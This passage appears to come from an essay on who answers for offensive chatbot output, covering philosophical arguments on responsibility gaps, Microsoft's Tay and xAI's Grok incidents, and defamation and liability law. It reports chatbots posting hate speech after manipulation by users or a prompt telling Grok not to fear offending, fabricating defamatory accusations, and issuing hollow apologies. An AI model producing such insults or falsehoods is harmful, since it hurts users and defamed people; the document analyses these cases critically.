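This is a convincing reply to the charge that the company despises its users, but it is not conclusive, because a company may steer only to please advertisers and care nothing about its users. The reply also covers only the kinds of offence that the developers tried to prevent. Veale describes a word filter by Darius Kazemi, the maker of the headline-swapping bot, that blocks slurs and words such as "lunatic" but allows most ordinary swearing, because Kazemi doesn't consider vulgarity offensive in itself. If a bot with this filter swears, that partly reflects Kazemi's standards. Similarly,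 a company that knows its classifier misses implicit hate, and does nothing about it, can't cite its work against swearing as proof of good will.

The argument is a much weaker reason for developers not to answer for the insult. A restaurant owner who trains the waiters well still has to deal with a guest whom one of them insults.

Developers who steer at full strength still make a judgement, because they choose how much fluency to give up and accept the remaining rate of offensive output. This matters to philosophers who, unlike Kiener, think people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. David Shoemaker is one of them and, as Kiener reports his view, a harm reflects someone's judgement if they still endorse their reason for acting afterwards, or if it makes sense for them to change how they make such decisions. The careful lorry driver meets neither condition, so Shoemaker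 concludes that he is not answerable.

After the insult, the company either still thinks 0.5% was low enough or has grounds to decide differently next time. By Shoemaker's standard, then, it seems answerable even though the driver isn't. The judgement it must defend is about how much risk is acceptable, not about the user's worth.

### The argument from foresight

The opposing argument is based on the same facts. The company measured the rate, chose the steering strength and released the chatbot for its own purposes, knowing that some users would be insulted. It therefore accepted those insults as a consequence of releasing its product and must answer for them.

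The two arguments rest on different comparisons. If 3% of the chatbot's replies would be offensive without steering, a million replies would include about 30,000 offensive ones. Steering would reduce that to about 5,000, and not releasing the chatbot would reduce it to zero. The developers can fairly say that they prevented 25,000 offensive replies compared with releasing the chatbot unsteered, but critics who compare the release with no chatbot at all can fairly say that the developers caused 5,000. The second comparison matters more to the user with the cover letter, since nobody forced the company to offer her a chatbot.

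The company might argue that the million replies did far more good than harm. If they did, the release may have been justified and the company may deserve no blame. But the company would still have an obligation to answer for the replies, and it would be meeting that obligation by offering this justification.

A company can foresee that its model will produce some insults without those insults being the company's own expression. Similarly, a dentist who knows that an injection will hurt doesn't give it in order to cause pain. But the dentist warns the patient, who can refuse. A company that knows how often its model produces offensive output and doesn't tell users denies them that choice, which makes the release harder to defend.

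Matthias denies that statistical foresight settles who is responsible. In a footnote, he imagines knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and objects that this doesn't guarantee against errors. He is right that such a figure doesn't predict any particular failure. But the company was deciding whether to release a chatbot that would insult about one in 200 users, and the rate was the information it needed for that decision.

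### The responsibility gap and its critics

Matthias's footnote is part of a larger argument. Makers of ordinary machines specify what their products will do, so either the maker or the operator has control. A machine that learns can develop behaviour that neither of them chose or could have predicted. Since responsibility requires control, it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and there is nobody else to hold responsible. Matthias calls this the "responsibility gap". In one of his examples, an executive misses an important meeting after waiting half an hour for a lift that keeps adapting to the building's traffic.

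A steered chatbot is usually easier to predict than this lift, which keeps learning after installation. Many language models keep the same weights until the developer releases a new version, so the developer can test the model that users will get, although no test covers every prompt.

Matthias's closest example is a program that looks for lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its programmer made it unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more likely. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if people know the program's limits beforehand, because society has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. A company that keeps its rate of offensive output secret cannot use that excuse, and society has made no comparable decision about insults in cover letters. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning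 lift without proper warnings.

Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists, and Tigard denies it in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). Löhr writes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that Tigard and other critics regard many of the standard examples as accidents, for which nobody should expect to find a culprit. Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility rather than too little, because engineers, testers, managers and users may all have to answer for the same harm. The danger then is that each refers a complaint to someone else.

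*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* takes a third position, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. This may be true when machines relieve people of agonising decisions, but deciding whether to insult a user is not an agonising decision.

Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that this dispute follows older ones about the nature of responsibility, especially about the importance of reactions such as resentment. This helps explain the disagreement about the chatbot. There may well be nobody responsible if responsibility means deserving the resentment people feel towards someone who insults them, but the company is an obvious candidate if it means owing the user an explanation. Matthias now seems to hold companies responsible too, since he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

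### Three changes to the case

The company's position changes if the prompt was hostile, if another company switched the steering off, or if the developer never measured the rate.

| Case | Did the developer cause the insult? | Could it control such insults? | Did it foresee them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent prompt | Yes | The rate, but not the particular reply | Yes, as a number |
| Hostile prompt | Together with the user | Less well | Only if it tested hostile prompts |
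| Deployer switched steering off | Together with the deployer | Only through the product's design and terms | If it knew that deployers could do this |
| Developer never measured | Yes | Yes, but without knowing the result | No, but it should have |

A 0.5% rate of offensive output on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to the rate on hostile ones, which is usually far higher. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts can't claim to know this risk, but it is common knowledge that some users will be hostile. A user who asks for an insult and gets one has little to complain about. But if he asks for abuse about a colleague and sends it to her, she has a complaint against him and perhaps against the developer.

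Kiener's account allows for both complaints. He rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, where each person's slice shrinks as more people share it. When two people's actions combine to cause a harm, both are answerable for it. The size of each person's contribution may still affect how strong their obligation is and whom the victim should approach first. Here, that is surely the user.

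Matthias uses a candle to explain how responsibility passes from a manufacturer to an operator. Someone who burns down the house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual, which for a candle is just common knowledge, sets out what the operator can expect and therefore control. An insult in reply to an innocent prompt resembles an exploding candle. But if a deployer, a company that builds a product on someone else's model, switches steering off against the manual's instructions, it takes over much of the responsibility.

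If the model gives offensive replies 3% of the time without steering and 0.5% with it, leaving steering on would have prevented about five in six of the deployer's offensive replies, though nobody could tell which ones. The developer is still responsible for supplying a model that needs steering and for how easy the steering is to remove. It bears more of the blame if it never explained what the steering switch does.

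A developer who never measured how often its model produces offensive replies can truthfully say that it did not foresee 5,000 insults in a million replies. But ignorance excuses only someone who was not negligent, as Löhr notes of lack of control. A test of 1,000 replies would almost certainly have turned up at least one offensive one. If ignorance were an excuse, developers would have a reason not to test. The foresight argument should therefore cover what a developer ought to have known as well as what it knew.

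The prevention argument is weaker here too, because a developer who steers a model and never checks the result has not tried very hard to prevent offensive output. Even if two chatbots insult people equally often, a developer who never measured how often is more to blame than one who did. Not measuring is also better evidence of indifference to users than any single insult.

### Whose speech is it?

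Whether an insult expresses the developers' attitudes also depends on whether a chatbot can speak for them. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, argued that some programs compose their own messages instead of passing on someone else's. For example, a program that gives driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk may produce a text no person has considered. But Nickel thinks it absurd to hold the program accountable for its output, and places responsibility "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all".

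To avoid the last possibility, Nickel suggests treating such a program as a proxy. In his example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour and leaves the details to her. Lisa does the talking, but anyone who wants to know why she bought that flour should ask Bart.

Bart sends Lisa, who is eight, to buy flour. Nickel holds Bart responsible for the purchase so long as Lisa does her job adequately. If she insulted the shopkeeper instead, it would be odd to say that Bart had insulted him, since Bart sent her only for flour. The shopkeeper could still reasonably complain to Bart for choosing to send an eight-year-old. Likewise, a company can be answerable to a user for a model's offensive output even though the words are not the company's own.

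Green and Michel, whom Löhr quotes, hold that text-generating systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Taken literally, this would mean that the engineers insulted the user with the cover letter. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, raise two objections to treating chatbots as proxies.

A general chatbot usually has no clear principal, the person or organisation for whom a proxy speaks. Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines fits the idea of a proxy better, because the department endorses whatever the system issues. A developer who steers a chatbot away from insults, by contrast, has tried to stop a whole class of outputs.

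The second objection, which Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn, is that the chatbot fits neither of the two kinds of proxy. One kind reads out a script, so the words belong entirely to the principal. The chatbot was not doing this, because nobody at the company wrote or approved the insult. The other kind works out what the principal would want to say, as a spokesperson does, which requires beliefs and an understanding of the principal. A chatbot with those abilities would be a speaker itself, and the proxy theory was meant to avoid that conclusion.

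These are good objections to the claim that developers speak through their chatbots. But developers may still have to answer for what their chatbots say, because people often have to answer for words they did not speak.

Williams and Bayne suggest instead that chatbots are "proto-asserters", somewhere between a thermometer and a competent adult speaker. They compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day. The toddler has some of the abilities needed to make a statement, but only in part. The proposal concerns statements of fact, and many insults state nothing. If it did extend to insults, the words might be partly the chatbot's own, but the developers could still be answerable for them, just as parents apologise when their toddler is rude to a guest.

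Löhr thinks that proxies can't account for everything a chatbot says, because speech creates obligations between particular people. If someone promises to mow a neighbour's lawn and doesn't, the neighbour has a special right to complain. Löhr imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that keeps adapting to its owner and sometimes gets the weather wrong while it learns. He argues that Amazon and its engineers can reasonably refuse to apologise for each such mistake, so nobody is accountable to the owner for the false statement. He prefers to solve this by widening the idea of responsibility so that it applies to the chatbot.

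Löhr argues for a new kind of responsibility gap, but he excludes sexist and racist output from it. He expects the company to take responsibility for such output because the company is in control of fixing the problem.

### Blaming the chatbot

Treating the chatbot as the speaker can draw attention away from the people who built it. Nickel warned in 2013 that whoever uses a proxy speaker may "muddy the waters" by denying any connection to its words. He imagines an airline that refuses to honour tickets its automated system sold at old prices, arguing that the system did not reflect its intentions. A company that blames an insult on "the AI" would be making the same argument.

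Dai (2024) explains in *Beyond Personhood* why the blame can't simply stay with the model. She uses three conditions that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set for holding anyone responsible. The agent must face a choice between something good and something bad, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai allows that a language model might meet all three when it selects one text over another. But it would then be responsible only for individual texts, not for broader patterns such as a thousand stories in which the villain is never a woman.

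Holding someone responsible also usually involves a penalty meant to change their behaviour, and Dai doubts that any penalty would work on a model. Developers can retrain it or steer it more strongly, but then they decide what counts as better behaviour. She recommends treating an AI system as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims settle on what to build. For the chatbot, this means asking who decided that 0.5% was acceptable, and whether the people likely to receive the insults had any say.

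Blaming developers can also be unfair. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) warns against holding individuals responsible for things they could not control. An engineer who ran the tests and reported the rate accurately should not take the blame for a manager's decision to release the model. A written record of who accepted the remaining risk protects that engineer and makes it harder for the manager to blame the chatbot.

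### Does the chatbot's apology change anything?

If the user objects to the insult, the chatbot will probably apologise. In *Chatbot apologies* (2025), Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that such an apology is worth about as much as a recorded apology to callers on hold. They told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130, and it replied that it was "really sorry" before asking what the question had been. If a chatbot apologises in response to any complaint, justified or not, its apology is not evidence that it has recognised a wrong.

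Magnus and colleagues compare chatbot apologies with the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology. Two of these are especially relevant here. The person apologising must have the standing to accept blame, which a bystander lacks, and must commit to not doing the same thing again. A chatbot can produce the words for both, but it can't take the blame in the company's place. Its promise to do better also doesn't change the steering strength, so the next user has the same 0.5% chance of getting an insult.

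Magnus and colleagues argue that a user who pretends a chatbot's apology is real learns nothing except a fiction about the chatbot. Some philosophers defend a similar pretence about chatbots' factual statements, because a user who treats those as claims can learn something true about the world. Magnus and colleagues accept that a future chatbot's apologies would at least be informative if it apologised only when it had made a mistake, and more strongly for worse ones.

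The developers may have trained the chatbot to apologise. Like steering, such training is weak evidence that they disapprove of insults, but the chatbot's apology doesn't count as their answer to the user. Kiener notes that answering for a harm sometimes takes only an acknowledgement of responsibility or an apology, but it has to come from someone who is answerable. A company could use its chatbot to deliver an apology that someone at the company had decided to make, just as it could send a letter. An apology that the model generates automatically is different, because perhaps nobody at the company knows about the insult.

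A fluent apology may make matters worse if the user accepts it and never complains to the company. Magnus and colleagues point out that developers benefit too when users know who is responsible for a failure. After a chatbot insults a user, a way to reach a person at the company would be more useful than a longer apology from the chatbot, because that person can explain why the company accepted the risk and ask for the steering to be changed.

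## How companies, courts and lawmakers assign responsibility

When a chatbot's offensive output causes a public scandal, the company behind it usually has to explain itself long before any court or regulator rules. Microsoft did so in 2016 and xAI in 2025, after their chatbots praised Hitler on social media.

### Tay and Grok

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, Motherboard reported, and Microsoft took it offline. A spokesperson first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

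A day later Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, published a fuller statement, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Lee still described a coordinated attack, but admitted a "critical oversight" and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He also wrote that the tweets "do not represent who we are or what we stand for". Microsoft therefore denied that the tweets expressed its views, and accepted responsibility only for failing to foresee the attack.

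Lee wrote that Microsoft had added many filters to Tay, run user studies and stress-tested it. The company had also been encouraged by the record of XiaoIce, a similar chatbot with some 40 million users in China. But Motherboard pointed out that XiaoIce had never been exposed to the kind of abuse common on Twitter, so its record was a poor guide to how Tay would behave there. No regulator is known to have taken action over Tay.

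Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which by 2025 also owned X, the former Twitter. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X, in some cases without any provocation. The company's account of the cause changed over the next few days:

- **8 July.** A post on Grok's account said that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). It gave no cause.
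- **9 July.** Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the blame on users.
- **11 July.** The xAI team apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed an update that had run for 16 hours and brought back some old instructions.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the instructions that xAI identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said these lines made Grok repeat hate speech already in a thread instead of refusing.

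The instructions were a prefix, and they steered Grok towards offence, much as Kini and colleagues' toxic system prompt later did with several open models. xAI blamed "deprecated code", but that explanation is incomplete because it covers how the instructions came back and not who wrote them. The passages that Engadget quotes don't name the writer or the person who approved the update. heise online's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok* reports that Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, noted that Musk had explicitly asked for an AI that would not avoid "politically incorrect" statements.

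Governments responded to Grok within days. On 9 July a court in Ankara blocked access to some of its posts for insulting Turkey's president, the republic's founder and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that about 50 posts were blocked. The same day Gawkowski asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. The Commission was already investigating X under that law and planned a technical meeting for the following Tuesday, according to the CNBC story in The Nightly, *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*. The Turkish court acted against the text itself, whereas the European law mainly concerns whether a company took adequate precautions.

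### What American law covers

Most of the text that a toxicity classifier flags is lawful in the United States, because the First Amendment protects rude and even hateful speech. Liability is limited to narrower cases, such as threats, false statements that damage a reputation, or advice that leads to an injury. Discrimination law may also apply, for example if an employer requires its staff to use a chatbot that produces racial abuse aimed at them.

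*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines three kinds of speech that could make a human speaker liable: defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and speech that causes a death. It finds "many roadblocks" to holding a model's makers liable for any of them. One is that liability often depends on what the speaker knew or intended. A model has no state of mind that a court would recognise, so the victim has to show that someone at the company had that knowledge or intention.

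Defamation has produced most of the court rulings so far. In Delaware, for example, a plaintiff has to show five things:

1. The statement was defamatory.
2. It reached a third party.
3. It was about the plaintiff.
4. The third party would understand its defamatory meaning.
5. It caused injury.

A user who sued for defamation because a chatbot called her worthless while helping with a cover letter would almost certainly lose. The insult is an opinion, not a false claim of fact, and nobody else read it. Polite falsehoods pose a greater legal risk. Henderson and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 gave users a false claim that their co-author Mark Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written articles about trade secrets, so the model may have associated his name with the subject. Steering against toxicity does little to reduce this risk.

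### Platform immunity and the design of the model

Internet companies in the United States have a strong defence against many such claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a forum user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but usually not the forum. The protection doesn't cover information the service helped to create.

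A chatbot's output is hard to place on either side of that line. Henderson and colleagues trace it to three sources: the training text, the way the developers trained the model, and the random sampling of tokens. Other people wrote the training text, which favours immunity, but the developers' choices count against it. Henderson and colleagues argue that any decision about immunity depends on the technical details of the system.

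Of the designs they compare, a system that only quotes existing web pages has the best claim to immunity, because someone else wrote every word. A system that summarises relevant pages in new sentences has a weaker claim, and one that generates an accusation found in no source has a weaker claim still. Developers who train a model on human feedback contribute further to its output by deciding which answers to reward.

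Steering could also weaken a developer's claim to immunity under Section 230. Running DExperts or adding a safety instruction puts more of the developer's choices into the wording, so a plaintiff could cite it as evidence that the developer helped to create the text. If courts denied immunity on that basis, developers who did nothing about offensive output would be legally safer than those who tried to reduce it. Another part of Section 230 protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. But that protection covers complaints about the removal, not a victim's complaint about offensive text that a steered chatbot still produced.

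In *Bouck*, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a social media platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), published by Katten, a law firm that advises advertisers, cautions that the court assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and that other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability. They want the law to reward specific technical work that makes models safer. Judges would then need to understand quite a lot about how a given model generates text.

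### What the courts have decided

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it replied that Walters had been accused of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, Walters had no part in that lawsuit and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

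OpenAI argued that it had not published anything. It called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" and pointed to its terms of use, under which users own their outputs and are responsible for them. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), the Georgia court let the case continue in January 2024 despite these arguments. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Evidence by then showed that the journalist had seen warnings about ChatGPT's accuracy, and the court found that a reasonable reader in those circumstances would not have believed the accusation.

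Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had the required state of mind. Under American law, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could make things up. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. The ruling did not address what would happen if someone had told the company about the falsehood beforehand.

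In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and she treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on either point. If other judges agree with her, a plaintiff could base a case on inadequate safeguards without having to show that anyone at the company intended or knew what the chatbot would say.

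The activist Robby Starbuck has sued two companies. He alleged that Meta's chatbot had falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Meta settled in August 2025 without a ruling and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot. That autumn, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that no American court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

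Starbuck then sued Google for $15 million over 22 statements generated by its AI tools, many of them accusing him of serious crimes. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true. It told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused the tools to produce them and had not named "a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, Reuters). Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026 (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

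The main difference from Walters's case is that Starbuck had complained first. He says he alerted Google in public posts in December 2023 and February 2024, and wrote to the company twice in the summer of 2025. Its legal department received both letters, and all 22 statements came after them. Adams held that it could be evidence of malice if the letters identified the false statements and the responsible people at Google could have acted but didn't.

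A plaintiff suing an organisation has to prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with malice. Those individuals are harder to identify here than at a newspaper, where an article has a writer and an editor, because nobody at Google read these sentences before users did. Google argued that telling its lawyers was not the same as telling the engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams was not convinced that the legal department was excluded, noting that managing such tools is "certainly a team effort". If later courts agree, a company could acquire the knowledge that makes it liable just by reading a letter sent to it.

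The ruling is a limited victory for Starbuck, because at this stage a Delaware judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide only whether success is possible, not whether it is probable. Adams therefore accepted for now two claims whose only source was the chatbot's output: that it had given 2,843,917 users false statements about Starbuck, and that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm him. A language model doesn't ordinarily have a record of its conversations with other people, so these claims may well be as fictional as the accusations against Starbuck. Both sides can test them once they exchange evidence.

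The decision also leaves the largest legal questions open. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and none of its three arguments relied on Section 230. Adams postponed deciding whether warnings about accuracy protect the company, because nobody had shown which users saw which warnings.

Another court has rejected a similar defence. It held that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, were "independent, new, and substantive statements" by Google, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the linked sources, but the court replied that the sources didn't support the summaries. It ordered Google to stop spreading the false statements or face fines of up to $285,000, and to pay 80% of the costs. Google plans to appeal. The two rulings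 conflict less than they seem to, because a warning that an answer may be wrong protects readers much less when the answer also cites sources that seem to confirm it.

### Whether failure rates and tests help a defendant

If a developer measures how often a model fails, a plaintiff may later use the results as evidence in court. Whether they help or hurt the developer depends on what the plaintiff has to prove.

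If the plaintiff is a public figure, a known failure rate probably does little harm to the developer's defence. Suppose tests show that one in 1,000 answers about named people contains a false accusation. The developer knows that false accusations will occur, but not which answers will contain them, and in Walters's case such general knowledge was not enough. A complaint about a specific falsehood is much more dangerous, because the developer can no longer claim ignorance if later outputs repeat it.

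Private individuals often have to prove only negligence. In Tennessee, for example, negligently failing to find out whether the statement was true can be enough. A known rate is then relevant evidence that the harm was foreseeable, which brings the law closer to the moral argument from foresight. But the same test results also show what the developer did about the risk. A record that the developer found a problem, compared several filters and adopted the best one would help the defence, while a record that a manager rejected an engineer's proposal for a cheap filter without giving a reason would help the plaintiff.

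Not testing is a poor way to avoid this, because a plaintiff can argue that any careful company would have tested, and researchers have published enough about offensive output since 2020 to make that argument easy. A company that did test might defend itself as Microsoft did in its statement about Tay. Microsoft could list its filters and stress tests, but it still had to concede that they had missed a foreseeable kind of abuse.

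The RISE Act, a US Senate proposal, would protect AI developers from certain lawsuits if they published their evaluation methods, performance figures, system prompts and known failure modes. They would have to update these documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, the proposal covers only AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work, so it wouldn't protect a company whose consumer chatbot insults people. Those professionals would remain liable to their own clients.

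### Three European laws

Some of what Grok posted would be illegal in much of Europe, whoever wrote it. Germany and several other countries make it a crime to deny the Holocaust or incite hatred against a religious group. The European Union's technology laws regulate the companies involved but don't define such crimes.

The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess how their services might spread illegal content and to reduce that risk. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The law applied to Grok's posts because they appeared publicly on X. It is less suited to private conversations in which a chatbot insults the user.

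The AI Act places most of its duties on "providers". The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, and providers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and sells it under its own name becomes the provider of the chatbot, but not of the model, and has to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. The Act doesn't set a maximum rate of offensive output or give people who are harmed a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025.

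Victims can instead seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, without requiring victims to prove negligence. The damage can be physical injury, property damage, data loss or medically recognised psychological harm. The directive does not cover reputational damage or insults that only upset someone. A vulnerable user who became clinically depressed after repeated abuse from a chatbot might have a claim if he could show that the chatbot was defective and had caused his illness.

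A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time made the defect impossible to discover. A developer who has measured a 0.5% rate of offensive output can't use this defense. Neither can a developer who never tested for it, because the defense fails if anyone could have discovered the defect. Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they will presume that the product was defective.

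### Developers, deployers and the American bills

Congress has passed no equivalent of these laws, but several members have proposed one. The broadest proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

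The word "unintended" matters because it would no longer be enough for developers to show that they had tried to prevent the harm. But the words "third parties" limit the rule. A user whom the chatbot insults is presumably not a third party, although a colleague it spreads lies about would be. It is also unclear whether writing a sentence would count as an "action". The sponsors seem to have had other dangers in mind. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs speaks of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. The bill would let states set stricter rules, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

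Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Other bills focus more on deployers. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for their own purposes or for a third party's use, and expressly includes developers. Under that definition, xAI would have been both the developer and the deployer of Grok on X.

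If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the AI LEAD Act could make the deployer liable in its place. The law firm Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the deployer would then owe the victim as much as the developer would have, and could try to recover the developer's share afterwards. A small business that builds a chatbot on a free model from a foreign laboratory would in practice carry the whole risk. The bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could affect terms of use like those OpenAI relied on against Walters.

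Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

| Law or proposal | Developer of the model | Business that deploys it |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Liable if a defect in the model makes the product defective | Liable if it sells the product as its own or substantially modifies it |
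| AI Act (EU) | Documents the model and, if it is among the most powerful, reduces systemic risks | Tells users they are dealing with a machine, if it sells the chatbot under its own name |
| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | Liable for unintended actions against third parties | Not the target of this rule |
| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | Liable for its product | Can stand in for a developer that is insolvent or out of reach |
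| Trump America AI Act (US draft) | Duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Duty to prevent foreseeable harm |

How liability is divided matters most when a deployer weakens the developer's safeguards. Azure customers, for instance, can loosen Microsoft's output filter. Under the European directive, a business that switched steering off might count as having substantially modified the product, and would then be liable as its manufacturer. The developer would argue that the defect arose from a change outside its control, but that argument is weaker if the developer provided the setting. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies must divide it between themselves.

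In July 2026, Delaware officials announced a plan that could complicate who is held responsible. It would create a new legal form, the AIC, that gives corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously (Claims Journal, 2026). Someone defamed by such a firm's chatbot could presumably sue the firm itself, but might collect nothing unless the law also required the firm to hold assets or insurance.
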